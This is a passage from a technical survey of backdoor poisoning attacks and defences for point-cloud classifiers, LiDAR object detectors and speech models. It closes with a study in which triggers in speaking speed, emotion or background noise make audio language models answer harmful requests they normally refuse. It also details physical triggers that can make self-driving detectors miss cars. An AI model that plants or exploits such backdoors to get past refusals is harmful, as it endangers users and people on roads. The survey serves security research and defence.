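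An attacker can also design the added cluster with outlier removal in mind, which makes the filter a much weaker defense. Xiang and colleagues tested a filter applied to inputs after training. On ModelNet40, it reduced the ASR of a cluster designed without regard to the filter from 92–95% to 2–63%. Three other designs kept an ASR of at least 81% in all 27 attacks on PointNet.

Filtering the training data can lower clean accuracy when the poisoned examples have wrong labels. In Gao and colleagues' test, filtering reduced the ball model's clean accuracy from 93.2% to 84.4%. This probably happened because removing the ball from a poisoned example leaves an ordinary object with a wrong label, which turns the backdoor attack into ordinary data poisoning. These examples made up 10% of the training set. The filter alone is a less likely cause, since a model poisoned with a different trigger and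 trained with the same filter still scored 92.9%.

### How random rotation erases the tilt

The filter has no effect on the rotation trigger, which adds no points. Rotation augmentation defeats this trigger. The trainer turns each training example by a random angle so that the model learns to recognise objects in any pose.

Gao and colleagues showed this with a 10° trigger and three ranges of random rotation. The middle columns of the table follow from the set-up, assuming the trainer rotates both poisoned and clean examples, since the trainer cannot tell them apart.

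| Random rotation in training | Clean examples end up at | Poisoned examples end up at | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 10° | 0° to 10° | 10° to 20° | 97.5% |
| 0° to 20° | 0° to 20° | 10° to 30° | 11.7% |
| 0° to 360° | any angle | any angle | 3.4% |

In the first row, no correctly labelled example is turned by more than 10°, so the model can still learn that a larger tilt means the target class. In the second row, the two ranges overlap between 10° and 20°. At the 10% poisoning rate of Gao and colleagues' main experiments, correctly labelled examples would outnumber poisoned ones in this overlap by nine to one. A model that treated a 10° tilt as the trigger would misclassify most of those examples, so training removes that rule. In the last row, the pose carries no information about the label.

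Nearly all the damage to the attack occurs between the first and second rows, when the random rotation begins to cover the trigger's angle. The trainer does not need to know that angle, since a full turn covers every angle. But Li and colleagues found that random rotation stopped their rotation trigger only when it was about the same axis as the trigger. Random rotation about any axis reduced the ball trigger's ASR by less than 10%, so a trainer who wants to stop both triggers needs both measures.

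Rotation about all three axes covers every possible tilt, but it can reduce the model's accuracy on clean data. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (Ning, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports clean accuracy on KITTI of around 85% with outlier removal and slight rotation, and 76% to 80% with full rotation added. Objects on a street rarely lie on their sides, so some of the training goes to poses the model will not encounter.

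### Bending the object

Gao and colleagues concluded that a robust trigger should be a change that routine augmentation is unlikely to produce. Their attack, IRBA, bends the object slightly. It picks several anchor points spread over the surface and, for each anchor, makes a copy of the cloud rotated and scaled around that anchor. It then moves each point to a weighted average of its positions in all the copies, giving more weight to copies whose anchors are nearby. Different parts of the object therefore move slightly differently, with smooth transitions between them.

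The bend leaves no isolated points for an outlier filter to remove. It also survives rotation, because a bent chair stays bent when turned and a straight one stays straight. Random rotation can therefore produce correctly labelled examples that contain the 10° tilt and so contradict that trigger, but none that contain the bend. With outlier removal and slight random rotation both in use, IRBA's ASR was between 73% and 99% over three datasets and four types of classifier. Under the same defences, the ASR never exceeded 30% for the ball trigger or 15% for the rotation trigger.

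A defender who knows about IRBA could add random bends of the same kind to the training examples. When Gao and colleagues tried this without giving the defender the attacker's exact settings, the attack success rate still ranged from 55% to 91%. Random bends rarely match the attacker's because a bend depends on several quantities, whereas a rotation about a known axis depends only on its angle.

People also found the bend hard to see. Twenty participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that samples had been modified. The ball scored 4.8 or 4.9, the bend between 1.4 and 2.4, and the rotation between 1.7 and 2.8.

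IRBA resembles WaNet's image warp in that both move existing content along a smooth field without adding anything. However, a warped image has to fit back onto the pixel grid, and interpolating the pixel values leaves faint artefacts, which some WaNet models learned instead of the warp. Bending a point cloud leaves no such artefacts because a point can move to any coordinates, so the model has one less unintended shortcut to learn. WaNet also warps every image in the same way, whereas IRBA chooses its anchors on the surface of each object, so the exact bend varies.

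### Triggers outside the geometry

The ball, the rotation and the bend all change where points are, but many classifiers also use features other than position. A LiDAR point usually includes its reflected intensity, which is the strength of the returning laser light. A point sampled from a 3D computer model can include a surface normal, which is the direction the surface faces.

SRBA, an attack by Ning and colleagues, adds the same amount to the extra features of some of the points and leaves every coordinate alone, so a plot of the poisoned object looks identical to the original. The attacker contributes data with wrong labels. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the ASR was at least 94.4% on three datasets and six types of classifier. A model that takes only coordinates as input would not receive the trigger.

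Ning and colleagues also repeated a test in which Gao and colleagues added progressively more preprocessing and augmentation during training. Each row of the table adds to the steps in the row above. The first number in each cell is from Gao and colleagues (PointNet++ on ModelNet10, 10% poisoned), and the second is from Ning and colleagues (PointNet on KITTI, 5% poisoned).

| Applied during training | Ball | Rotation | IRBA | SRBA |
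|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100% / 99.9% | 98.3% / 62.8% | 98.1% / 74.3% | – / 98.7% |
| outlier removal | 17.2% / 0.03% | 98.6% / 61.7% | 97.2% / 70.8% | – / 99.2% |
| + rotation up to 20°, one axis | 11.7% / 0.4% | 8.4% / 1.0% | 96.6% / 70.7% | – / 99.5% |
| + full rotation, three axes | 28.9% / 4.3% | 13.7% / 1.3% | 72.4% / 50.3% | – / 99.8% |
| + scaling, shifting, dropped points, jitter | 9.3% / 4.5% | 9.1% / 1.5% | 47.5% / 21.6% | – / 99.6% |

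The two groups agree on which measure stops which trigger, although they used different data and models. They also agree that IRBA withstands the two measures it was designed to resist but becomes less effective as others are added. This may be because random jitter and missing points obscure a small bend.

SRBA's perfect record is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because all seven operations act on coordinates or delete points, and none changes the intensity of a point that remains. Ning and colleagues ran a fairer test by adding random noise to the extra features during training. The ASR was 73% to 84% for triggers that shifted between 200 and 800 points, but only 39% on ModelNet10 and 33% on KITTI for a trigger that shifted all 1,024. The noise weakened the attack in every case, although Ning and colleagues call this defence ineffective. The result resembles that of the rotation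 experiment, since the noise acts on all the points and most weakened the trigger that also shifted all of them.

A change that is invisible in a plot can still be large. Ning and colleagues measured how far each attack shifts the distribution of a cloud's points, including their features. On ModelNet10, SRBA scored 2.92, the highest of the five attacks they compared, while IRBA scored 1.37 and the ball 0.94. A defender might therefore catch the standard version of SRBA from the statistics of the extra features alone. A weaker version scored only 0.73 but still had an ASR of 93.75%.

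### One sphere, several target classes

In all these attacks, a trigger leads to one target class, but STONE, by Shan and colleagues, lets the attacker choose among several classes when presenting the trigger. The trigger is always a small sphere, and its position selects the label. For example, a sphere in one corner of the space around the object might make the classifier output "table", while a sphere in the opposite corner might make it output "toilet".

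This works only if the model distinguishes the positions. Shan and colleagues trained a PointNet with the sphere in one place and then moved it. The ASR fell from nearly 100% to about 5% when the sphere was 0.26 away, in a space one unit wide. They explain the drop with a simplified model in which a classifier labels an input by its similarity to the training examples. At a distance d from the trained position, the probability of the target class is roughly

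g(d) = (A + B·s(d)) / (C + B·s(d)), with s(d) = exp(−kd²)

Here A is the input's similarity to clean examples of the target class, C is its similarity to all clean examples, and B is its similarity to the poisoned examples when the sphere is in its trained position. The constant k sets how quickly the similarity to poisoned examples fades. With the made-up values A = 1, C = 10 and B = 90, the probability is 91% at the trained position. It falls to 17% when s(d) is 0.01, and approaches A/C, or 10%, when the sphere is far away, the same as with no trigger. The formula assumes that similarity fades instead of deriving this from a real network, so the measured drop is better evidence.

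With four target classes and a total poisoning rate of 1%, the average attack success rate was between 94.4% and 99.1% for single spheres and at least 99.3% for pairs of spheres. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

On a vision transformer, by contrast, a strong trigger trained in the central patch worked in almost every position. A transformer receives a patch's content and position separately, whereas a point in a cloud consists only of its position, so moving a cluster changes the network's input. An attacker can still train for a movable ball. When Li and colleagues varied the ball's size and position at random, the ASR stayed high.

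Shan and colleagues tested only one defence, outlier removal. Random rotation would be a harder test for STONE, because rotating a training example can move a sphere to a position that represents another label.

### Defences that damage the input on purpose

Outlier removal and augmentation are routine steps that also disturb some triggers. PointCRT and CloudFort are dedicated backdoor defences that examine each input at inference time.

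*PointCRT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) detects triggered inputs by corrupting each input in various ways and to various degrees and checking when the predicted label changes. A triggered input may keep its label under corruption that would change a clean input's label, or its label may change sooner than a clean input's would. The method requires no assumption about what the trigger looks like, but it needs some clean examples for comparison, which a user who has only a poisoned dataset may lack. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar test for images.

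A detector of this kind depends on triggered inputs reacting differently from clean ones when damaged. Ning and colleagues tested a related detector, STRIP, which overlays the input with clean objects and flags it if the label rarely changes. STRIP detected inputs with the ball trigger, which survives the overlay, but could not tell SRBA's triggered inputs from clean ones. The overlay destroys SRBA's trigger, so the label changes as it would for a clean object.

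*CloudFort* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence meant to recover the correct label as well. It needs no clean data or retraining. Three planes divide the space around the object into eight regions, and the defence classifies the object eight times, each time with a different region removed. If the object carries a cluster of added points, seven of the eight versions should still contain the cluster and get the target label, while the version without it should get the true label. The defence repeats this with the planes turned by 45° about each of the three axes, for a total of 32 versions.

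CloudFort treats the input as containing a trigger if at least three of the four sets of eight predictions contain disagreements and only a few different labels appear. The true label should then appear about four times in the 32 predictions, so CloudFort returns the label whose count is closest to four. If either condition fails, it keeps the original prediction.

Lan and colleagues tested CloudFort against PCBA on eight pairs of classes and three types of classifier. For seven pairs, the ASR fell to 14% or less, and the defence restored the true class for at least 75% of triggered objects. For the eighth pair, cars misclassified as plants, the ASR stayed between 63% and 94%. The team suspects that the model represents cars and plants similarly, because one car lay among the plants in a plot of the model's features. Cars were much easier to protect when the target class was flower pots (6%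 ASR) or bathtubs (18%). The defence can therefore work for cars, but a single failed pair is weak evidence for the team's explanation.

Clean accuracy with CloudFort was 79% to 85%, while unpoisoned models of the same three types scored 88.5% to 91.5% on the same dataset in Xiang and colleagues' experiments. The training may have differed, but losing several points of accuracy on ordinary inputs is a large sacrifice for protection against rare inputs that contain a trigger. CloudFort also needs more than 30 predictions per input.

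CloudFort, like the blocking defence for vision transformers, relies on the trigger being in one place. Removing one of the eight regions of a tilted or bent object leaves the other seven tilted or bent, and a shift in intensity spread over the whole surface would also remain in those seven. STONE's paired spheres could also defeat CloudFort if they lie in different regions, since every version of the object would then keep at least one of them.

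## Physical triggers for LiDAR detectors

The point-cloud classifiers described so far receive one object, already separated from its surroundings, and return one label. A LiDAR detector in a self-driving car receives a scan of a whole street, with around 100,000 points, and must find the objects in it. For each car, pedestrian or cyclist it finds, it outputs a class, a confidence score and a 3D box that gives the object's position, size and direction.

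Many detectors first divide the space into cells. VoxelNet and SECOND use small 3D blocks, while PointPillars uses vertical columns. A network turns the points in each cell into features, and later layers use these features to predict boxes. A nearby car may fill many cells, but a distant pedestrian may produce only a few points.

The target output is usually a missing or shrunken box, either of which could cause a crash. An attacker who contributes training data adds the trigger to cars in the scans and deletes or shrinks their boxes. Researchers usually report clean performance as mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100% that falls when a detector misses objects, detects objects that aren't there or draws boxes in the wrong place.

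### Why an inserted trigger may not survive the sensor

In a digital experiment, the attacker adds points directly to the data, but a real scanner records a point only where a laser pulse hits a surface and enough light comes back. In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, the first study of backdoors in these detectors, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) point out that moving or deleting existing points would mean changing the shape of the car. Adding an object is easier, but the attacker does not fully control which points the scanner records from it.

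The number of points depends on distance, because the pulses leave the scanner at fixed angles and spread apart. A flat plate of width w and height h at distance d returns about s·w/d points across and s·h/d points down, where s depends on the scanner's resolution. The total is therefore

N ≈ s²·w·h / d²

A plate that returns 144 points at 5 metres would return 36 at 10 metres and only 4 at 30 metres.

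The recorded intensity also depends on the surface's angle and material. Polished metal reflects light like a mirror, so most of a pulse bounces away from the scanner unless it hits the metal nearly head-on. A matte surface scatters light in all directions, so some of it returns from almost any angle. A trigger that changes only the recorded intensity, like SRBA's, would need a surface that reflects the right amount of light back to the scanner under all these conditions.

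A large object avoids much of this difficulty. Zhang and colleagues used a group of extra points as the trigger, like PCBA's added cluster, but calculated where laser pulses would hit a real object and placed the points there. They used a surrogate model to choose a position on the car's roof, and deleted the triggered cars' bounding boxes. In KITTI scans with a digital ball 0.4 metres in radius, the detector missed 92% of triggered cars. With a radius of 0.2 metres, it missed 71%.

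They then drove a car with a real LiDAR scanner towards a parked sedan, from 30 metres away to 5. The ASR was 96% over 187 scans with a cargo bag on the sedan's roof, and 97% over 130 scans with an exercise ball. Many of these scans show the same car from similar positions, so they are weaker evidence than scans of as many different cars would be. Even so, the large triggers worked at least as well on the road as in the benchmark. The ASR was still 95% when the sedan was moving, but fell to 76% when the team replaced the bag with a smaller cardboard box.

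A person checking the poisoned scans could notice cars without boxes. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried attaching the trigger to fake vehicles, which are clusters of points that the surrogate detects as cars but that don't look like cars to a person. Fifty participants identified the fakes in only 13.5% of their observations. The ASR on the road was 94% for the bag and 89% for the ball.

Adding correctly labelled cars with various objects on their roofs to the training data reduced the original attack's ASR from 94% to between 72% and 77%. Random rotation weakened the tilt trigger on single objects more than this. Training with roof objects is also harder to get right because the defender has to guess the trigger's shape, size and position.

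### MOBA: modelling the material

In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) tried to replace an easily seen trigger, a cargo bag on the roof, with a small flat plate that looks like an ordinary car sticker. Their attacker contributes data with altered bounding boxes and has no access to the victim's model or training. Because a small plate returns few points, the team tried to predict how bright those points would be.

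They first scored materials by how well they reflect laser light:

score = λ·R(mirror) + (1 − λ)·R(diffuse)

Here R(mirror) is the mirror-like reflection, R(diffuse) is the light scattered in all directions, and λ sets the balance between them. The team set λ to 0.2, which favours materials that stay visible from many angles. They later tested physical triggers made of each material.

| Material | Mirror-like | Diffuse | Score | ASR in the physical test |
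|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide paint | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 95.9% |
| Aluminium | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 37.3% |
| Copper | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 78.4% |
| Paper | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 46–51% |

The material ranked first by score also did best in the test, but the score predicted the results of the others poorly. Aluminium ranked second by score but last in the test, behind paper. The top-ranked material also depends on λ. With these figures, a metal would rank first at any λ above about 0.25.

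The next step was to simulate the painted plate in KITTI scans for training. A standard model of rough surfaces predicts brightness from the angles at which light arrives and leaves, but the attacker does not know these angles for each scan. Chaturvedi and colleagues averaged over them, which gives

R ≈ (ρ/π)·(A + 4B/(3π))

where ρ is the share of light the surface scatters, and A and B depend on its roughness. The formula contains no angle, so the whole plate gets one brightness. The number of simulated points falls with distance, as a real scanner's would.

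The simulated plate appeared only in training. For the test, Chaturvedi and colleagues put a real plate on a car's rear window and made about 500 paired camera and LiDAR recordings outdoors, at various distances and angles. The attack was meant to shrink the car's bounding box. With the trigger in 15% of the training data, the ASR was 93.9% on VoxelNet, 94.0% on SECOND and 90.2% on PointPillars, with a clean mAP of around 90%. With 5% of the data poisoned, the ASR on VoxelNet was 70%.

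It is less clear that the reflection model deserves the credit. On MVX-Net, a detector that combines LiDAR with a camera, the team compared four ways of setting the simulated brightness:

| Brightness of the simulated plate | ASR on real recordings |
|---|---|
| from the reflection model | 95.91% |
| random | 91.83% |
| fixed at 0.5 | 79.59% |
| none | 81.63% |

Random brightness did almost as well as the model. All four percentages match whole-number counts out of 49 (47, 45, 39 and 40), so the comparison may have used about 50 test cases, in which case the model beat random values by only two cases. The whole-number counts also suggest that the ASR reported here is the share of boxes that shrank, although the paper defines it for this attack as the proportion by which the boxes shrink.

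The evidence is clearer for matching the number of points to the distance. Without this matching, the ASR fell to between 80% and 86% on the four detectors. In a separate test by distance, the ASR fell from 80% to 30% at medium range and from 100% to 69% at close and long range.

Chaturvedi and colleagues report that MOBA beats earlier physical attacks by more than 41 percentage points on average. However, they tested the earlier attacks with MOBA's small plate instead of the large objects those attacks had used. With the plate, Zhang and colleagues' method reached only 34% to 43%, compared with 96% and 97% on the road with a bag and a ball. The comparison suggests that a small trigger needs careful simulation, but it does not show that the earlier attacks fail in real scenes.

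### Mirage: correct labels and 16 poisoned scans

The attackers in both of these studies can change the bounding boxes, but *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) assumes an attacker who cannot change any labels, does not know the victim's model and does not control its training. In its scenario, the attacker places an object on or near cars on a street where a data-collection vehicle will pass, so the trigger enters the dataset with correct labels. The attacker wants the detector to misclassify a pedestrian or cyclist as a car.

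Parsons and Li trained a surrogate detector to recognise cars, then adjusted the positions of points in a ball-shaped cluster until the surrogate detected a car wherever the cluster was. They added the cluster to one car in each of 16 of the 3,260 KITTI training scans, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and fine-tuned PointPillars on the full set. This was meant to teach PointPillars to treat the cluster as one more sign of a car.

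When they put the cluster on pedestrians and cyclists, the detector replaced 63% of the pedestrians and 83% of the cyclists with a car. The average was 73%, compared with 42% for a ball of randomly placed points put through the same procedure. These rates count any car detected within 3 metres of the trigger, even with a confidence of only 0.1.

Almost any dense ball of points seems to hide the original object. The random ball made the detector miss every pedestrian and cyclist, while the optimised one made it miss 99%. Optimising the points therefore mainly changed what the detector reported in the object's place.

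The experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from the backdoor. The surrogate already recognizes the cluster as a car, so the cluster might also fool an unpoisoned detector, which would make it an adversarial example. Testing the same cluster on an unpoisoned PointPillars would show whether it does, since the comparison with a random ball cannot. The success rate tended to rise with the poisoning rate, reaching 83% at best, so the poisoning probably contributes something.

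The result was weaker on SECOND, even with a poisoning rate of 10% and looser scoring. The optimised cluster turned 47.5% of the objects into cars, fewer than the random ball's 56.5%. When Parsons and Li counted only car detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, the rates were 25.5% for the optimised cluster and 8.0% for the random ball.

Clean mAP on PointPillars fell by 6.1 percentage points. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of this drop to the extra fine-tuning, because the model poisoned with the random ball lost 7.7 points. But both models were poisoned, so separating the effect of poisoning from that of fine-tuning would require a model fine-tuned on clean data alone.

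All these results come from KITTI recordings with digitally added points. Parsons and Li have not built the trigger, but they argue that reflective parts on a thin frame could reproduce it. The device they sketch is about 0.4 metres wide and designed to make objects disappear, whereas getting objects misclassified as cars worked well only once the ball was about 2 metres wide. The experiment also adds 1,000 points to an object whatever its distance and leaves the object's own points in place. A real scanner would record fewer points on a distant trigger, and the trigger would block some of the pulses that would have reached the pedestrian.

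### BadFusion: a trigger that only the camera sees

Zhang and colleagues suggested adding a camera as a defence, since the camera might still recognise a car that the LiDAR detector misses. MOBA's results on MVX-Net, which uses both sensors, show that this does not always help. The ASR for shrinking boxes was 95.9%, although the training images contained no trigger. The ASR for making the car disappear was 58.3%, compared with 95.3% on VoxelNet, which uses no camera.

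If a detector also uses a camera, an attacker can target it through the camera image. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) put a trigger only in that image and tried to change the 3D box. This is hard because many of these detectors project each LiDAR point onto the image and attach the image features at that spot to the point, so parts of the image where no LiDAR point lands have little influence on the result.

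LiDAR points typically landed on only 25 to 35 of the 225 pixels in a 15 × 15 square trigger. Those pixels changed from scan to scan, so the detector received different colours from a detailed pattern each time. BadFusion uses a nearly uniform colour, which looks much the same whichever pixels the points land on, and places the trigger where many points are likely to fall. A second network predicts that area from the image alone, because an attacker on the road would not have the victim's LiDAR data.

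The team compared BadFusion with three older image triggers on KITTI, with 15% of the training data poisoned and smaller bounding boxes as the target output.

| Detector | Older triggers, ASR | BadFusion, ASR | Clean mAP, no backdoor → BadFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 39–49% | 95.3% | 93.8% → 88.7% |
| Focals Conv-F | 5–8% | 90.5% | 94.8% → 95.1% |
| EPNet | 6%, 92% and 95% | 92.4% | 94.4% → 95.7% |

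The older triggers did even worse on MVX-Net than their ASR suggests. The MVX-Net models backdoored with them often shrank boxes whether or not the trigger was present, and their clean mAP fell to between 19% and 65%. On EPNet, two of the three older triggers worked about as well as BadFusion. EPNet blends the image features around each LiDAR point, so pixels that no point hits can still affect the output. This supports the explanation that the other two detectors resist ordinary image triggers because they sample the image sparsely.

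Enlarging the trigger square to 20 × 20 pixels in both training and testing lowered the ASR on MVX-Net from 95.3% to 62.4%. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest this happened because the number of pixels reaching the detector varied more from scan to scan with the larger square. When they trained with the small square and enlarged it only for the test, the ASR rose slightly, to over 97%. Adding a few pixels of other colours, as a real sticker might have, reduced the ASR to 79.5%.

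BadFusion tested its trigger only by inserting it digitally into KITTI images, so the tests did not include changes in lighting, glare or viewing angle that could alter a real sticker's colour. The later MOBA recordings included a version of BadFusion, which reached an ASR of 63.3% on MVX-Net. But that version also put a trigger in the LiDAR data, so the result does not show whether a sticker that affects only the camera image would work on a real road.

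## Tones, everyday sounds and voices in audio models

A trigger for a speech model, like one for a LiDAR detector, may have to pass through a real scene and a sensor before it reaches the model. The sensor is a microphone, which measures air pressure thousands of times per second. The list of measurements is the waveform, and the number taken per second is the sampling rate. At 16 kHz, a common rate for speech, one second of sound becomes 16,000 numbers.

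For most speech models, software first converts these numbers into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other and strength shown as brightness. It does this by cutting the waveform into short overlapping windows and calculating how strong each frequency is in each window. With windows of 25 milliseconds that start every 10 milliseconds, one second of sound gives 98 columns. Many systems then compress each column into a few dozen numbers that describe its overall shape.

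### Stamping a square on a spectrogram

Since a spectrogram is a picture, the simplest way to adapt BadNets is to paste a square on it. Xin, Lyu and Ma describe an earlier attack of this kind in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2023), and point out that it is hard to use once the model is running, because the attacker would have to turn the altered spectrogram back into a waveform and play it to the microphone.

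Much of the square would be lost on the way. A spectrogram usually records the strength of each frequency but not the timing of its waves, so the attacker has to guess the timing. Neighbouring windows also share 15 of their 25 milliseconds, which means that a bright column cannot stand right next to a dark one, and the square's edges blur. Finally, a pasted square replaces the pixels beneath it, whereas a sound played in a room only adds to the speech:

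x' = x + α·t

Here x is the speech, t is the trigger sound and α sets the trigger's volume. Attacks designed for audio usually start from the waveform.

### An ultrasonic tone and the sampling-rate limit

In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) used a 21 kHz tone, just above the range of human hearing, as the trigger. Their attacker contributes mislabeled training data and does not know the model. The data came from Speech Commands, a collection of one-second recordings of single words, and the target output was the word "on" or "off".

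For two convolutional networks, the attack success rate was close to 100% with fewer than 1% of the recordings poisoned. With 30 possible words, 80 poisoned recordings were 0.21% of the training set. Clean accuracy hardly changed with ten words, but with 30 words it fell from 95.1% to 93.5% on the larger network. A third network, which processes the sound in sequence and uses attention, was harder to backdoor.

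Longer tones worked better. A 20-millisecond tone falls in only four or five of the 98 windows, while a one-second tone falls in all of them. Splitting a short tone into five pieces spread over the recording also helped, especially on the smaller convolutional network and the attention-based network. People cannot hear the tone, so the attacker has little reason to keep it short.

The team then put a backdoored model in an Android app and played the tone through loudspeakers. The ASR stayed above 80% at distances of up to 1 metre with home cinema speakers, but with a laptop it was high only when the phone was right beside the computer. The backdoor worked reliably only in silence, because ordinary speech drowned out the tone. An attacker with this equipment could therefore insert a command when nobody was speaking, but could not reliably change a spoken one.

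The attack also depends on the sampling rate. A system has to take more than two samples per cycle to record a frequency, so it can only capture frequencies below half its sampling rate. A 21 kHz tone therefore needs a rate above 42 kHz. A system that resamples speech to 16 kHz removes everything above 8 kHz, including the tone, before the model receives the recording.

Speech Commands uses 16 kHz, so Koffas and colleagues first converted the recordings to 44.1 kHz. Conversion adds samples but cannot restore missing frequencies, so the clean recordings had practically no sound above 8 kHz, where the tone was. Speech recorded at 44.1 kHz would contain some natural sound there, which might make the tone harder to learn. Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that 16 kHz is preferred for speech systems, but note that some public transcription services accept higher rates.

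Xin and colleagues tested the limit by adding the tone to Speech Commands without raising the sampling rate. The attack success rate was 14.58% on a convolutional network and 2.45% on a sequential one. Guessing among ten words would give about 10%. The same tone reached 99.79% on a dataset of eating sounds, which presumably has the higher sampling rate, although the paper appears to swap the two rates when describing the datasets.

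Later papers seem to contradict this result. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an attack success rate of 95% to 99% for an ultrasonic trigger on Speech Commands. Audio sampled at 16 kHz cannot contain an ultrasonic tone, so these tests must have used a higher sampling rate or a different signal. The signal may have been a false tone, because software that reduces the rate to 16 kHz without first filtering out high frequencies turns a 21 kHz tone into an audible one at 5 kHz.

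A filter that blocks frequencies above human hearing easily removes the tone, even at a high sampling rate. Cai and colleagues also point out that the tone is plainly visible on a spectrogram, so someone who inspects the data may easily spot it even though nobody can hear it.

### Everyday sounds and voice activity detection

An audible sound avoids the sampling-rate limit, and people may ignore it if it is ordinary enough. Xin and colleagues used rain, a whistle and a bird call as triggers. On the same 16 kHz recordings on which the ultrasonic tone had failed, all three reached an ASR of at least 96% at a poisoning rate of 5%. A tenth of a second of rain was enough for an ASR above 90%. The team also recorded people speaking while cicadas sang outside, and the ASR remained high with the cicadas as the trigger.

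The attack also worked when the poisoned recordings were correctly labeled. With 1,000 of them, its success rate on the convolutional network exceeded 90%. With ten classes of similar size, 1,000 recordings are roughly half of the target class, so a data contributor would need to supply a large share of that class.

The target output in these experiments is one word from a fixed list, whereas Whisper, a widely used speech model from OpenAI, writes out whole sentences. In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) imagined a laboratory that fine-tunes Whisper to control a robotic vehicle. They recorded seven people reading 100 instructions and poisoned part of the data by adding a car horn, a finger snap, a forklift alarm or hydraulic lift noise before or after the speech, and an extra command such as "turn left" to the transcript.

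At a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 85 of 1,700 training clips, the average attack success rate was around 90% when the sound came next to speech. One-word and four-word commands worked about equally well. The hydraulic lift sound did worse when played alone, at barely 60%, perhaps because it resembled the industrial background noise in the clean training data. Poisoning changed the word error rate by less than half a percentage point. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

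Bartolini and colleagues then tried to remove the triggers with voice activity detection. This routine preprocessing step uses a small model to score short pieces of a recording by how likely they are to contain speech, then discards the pieces with low scores. It nearly eliminated the finger snap and the hydraulic lift. In the worst case, a car horn right after speech, the attack success rate fell only from about 90% to 60%. The detector's score for each piece depends partly on the pieces before it, so a short sound at the end of a sentence may pass as speech.

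The filter also discarded some real speech. With the team's recommended settings, the word error rate rose from 1% to 4%, a serious drawback for a system that takes spoken commands. All the tests used digitally added sounds, so they do not show how well the triggers or the filter would work in a noisy factory.

### One click for each target speaker

A speaker identification model determines who is speaking. An attacker who wants to impersonate several people needs a separate trigger for each. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used clicks from objects such as pens and keyboards as triggers. Each click lasted 220 milliseconds and appeared at a random point in the recording. The model had to distinguish 5,994 speakers, and the attacker supplied wrong labels.

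| Target speakers | Poisoned recordings per target | Average ASR | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,062 | 97.5% | – |
| 5 | about 1,010 | 83.7% | 79–90% |
| 10 | about 1,010 | 72.3% | 54–94% |
| 20 | 1,035 | 75.4% | 53–93% |
| 50 | 414 | 66.0% | 50–93% |

The paper's headline figure for 50 speakers is 95.04%, but that is the ASR for the best single target in a version that also varied the volume of the clicks. The average in that version was 60% to 69%. The ASR was lower with 50 targets partly because each click had fewer than half as many poisoned recordings as in the experiment with 20 targets.

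The model rarely confused one click with another, even when there were 50 different clicks. When Fortier and colleagues used the same click for 20 targets, the model predicted the intended person only 5.08% of the time and one of the other 19 targets 94.71% of the time, about what a random choice among the 20 would give. The model had learned to associate the click with all 20 targets, but the click didn't indicate which one was intended.

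The attack transferred poorly to speaker verification, in which a system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. The target is usually absent from the training data, so the attacker has to use a similar-sounding speaker from that data instead. When the team reused the poisoned model with 20 targets, the attack success rate was mostly below 20%. When they chose the 20 most similar pairs of speakers in advance, it passed 90% for several pairs, but such close matches are rare.

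### Changing the pitch or the voice

A listener or a filter can detect a click or a car horn because it is separate from the speech. Cai and colleagues changed the speech itself. Their first attack raises the pitch of the whole recording by five semitones, which multiplies every frequency by 2^(5/12), or about 1.33, so a voice at 200 Hz moves to about 267 Hz. It also hides a short high tone under the loudest part of the recording. Their second attack converts the recording to another person's voice, which changes its timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different on the same note.

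Both attacks used wrong labels and a poisoning rate of 1%. Across four kinds of model and two versions of Speech Commands, the ASR was 90% to 97% for pitch and 92% to 99.6% for timbre. Ten listeners judged 98% of the pitch samples and all of the timbre samples natural. They judged none of the samples from three earlier audible attacks natural, although they heard only five samples per attack.

The pitch attack combines an added high tone with a transformation that raises the pitch of the voice. When models trained with both were tested without the tone, the raised pitch alone still gave an ASR of 65% on one dataset and 71% on the other. A defender who filters out the tone therefore removes only part of the trigger. In models trained with pitch alone, the ASR rose from 5–38% for a shift of one semitone to 73–86% for a shift of five. People's voices naturally differ by a semitone or more, so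 clean recordings probably keep the model from learning a small shift as a trigger, much as randomly rotated objects do with a small tilt.

When Cai and colleagues played the triggered recordings through computer speakers to a phone half a metre away, the average attack success rate was 53% for pitch and 80% for timbre. They suspect that the equipment captured the high tone badly. This is plausible because the 53% is not far below the rate for pitch without the tone.

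Both attacks were weaker when the poisoned samples kept their correct labels, as is also the case for images. With 9% of the samples poisoned, the average attack success rate was 81% for pitch and 73% for timbre. If the 9% refers to the whole training set, the attacker altered nearly every example of the target word, since each of the ten words makes up about a tenth of the data.

### Audio language models

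An audio language model answers spoken questions, so the target output of a backdoor can be a full answer rather than a wrong word. In *Hidden in the Noise* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker wants the model to answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The team fine-tuned three open models on spoken requests, 5% of which contained a trigger and were paired with a compliant answer. Clean performance here is the share of trigger-free harmful requests that the model refuses.

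The team compared five triggers and tested whether voice activity detection would remove them. They used the same detection tool that Bartolini and colleagues had used on Whisper. The figures are averages over the three models.

| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, voice activity detection |
|---|---|---|
| Changed speaking speed | 100% | 83.3% |
| Emotional tone of voice | 100% | 76.3% |
| Background noise | 88.7% | 1.3% |
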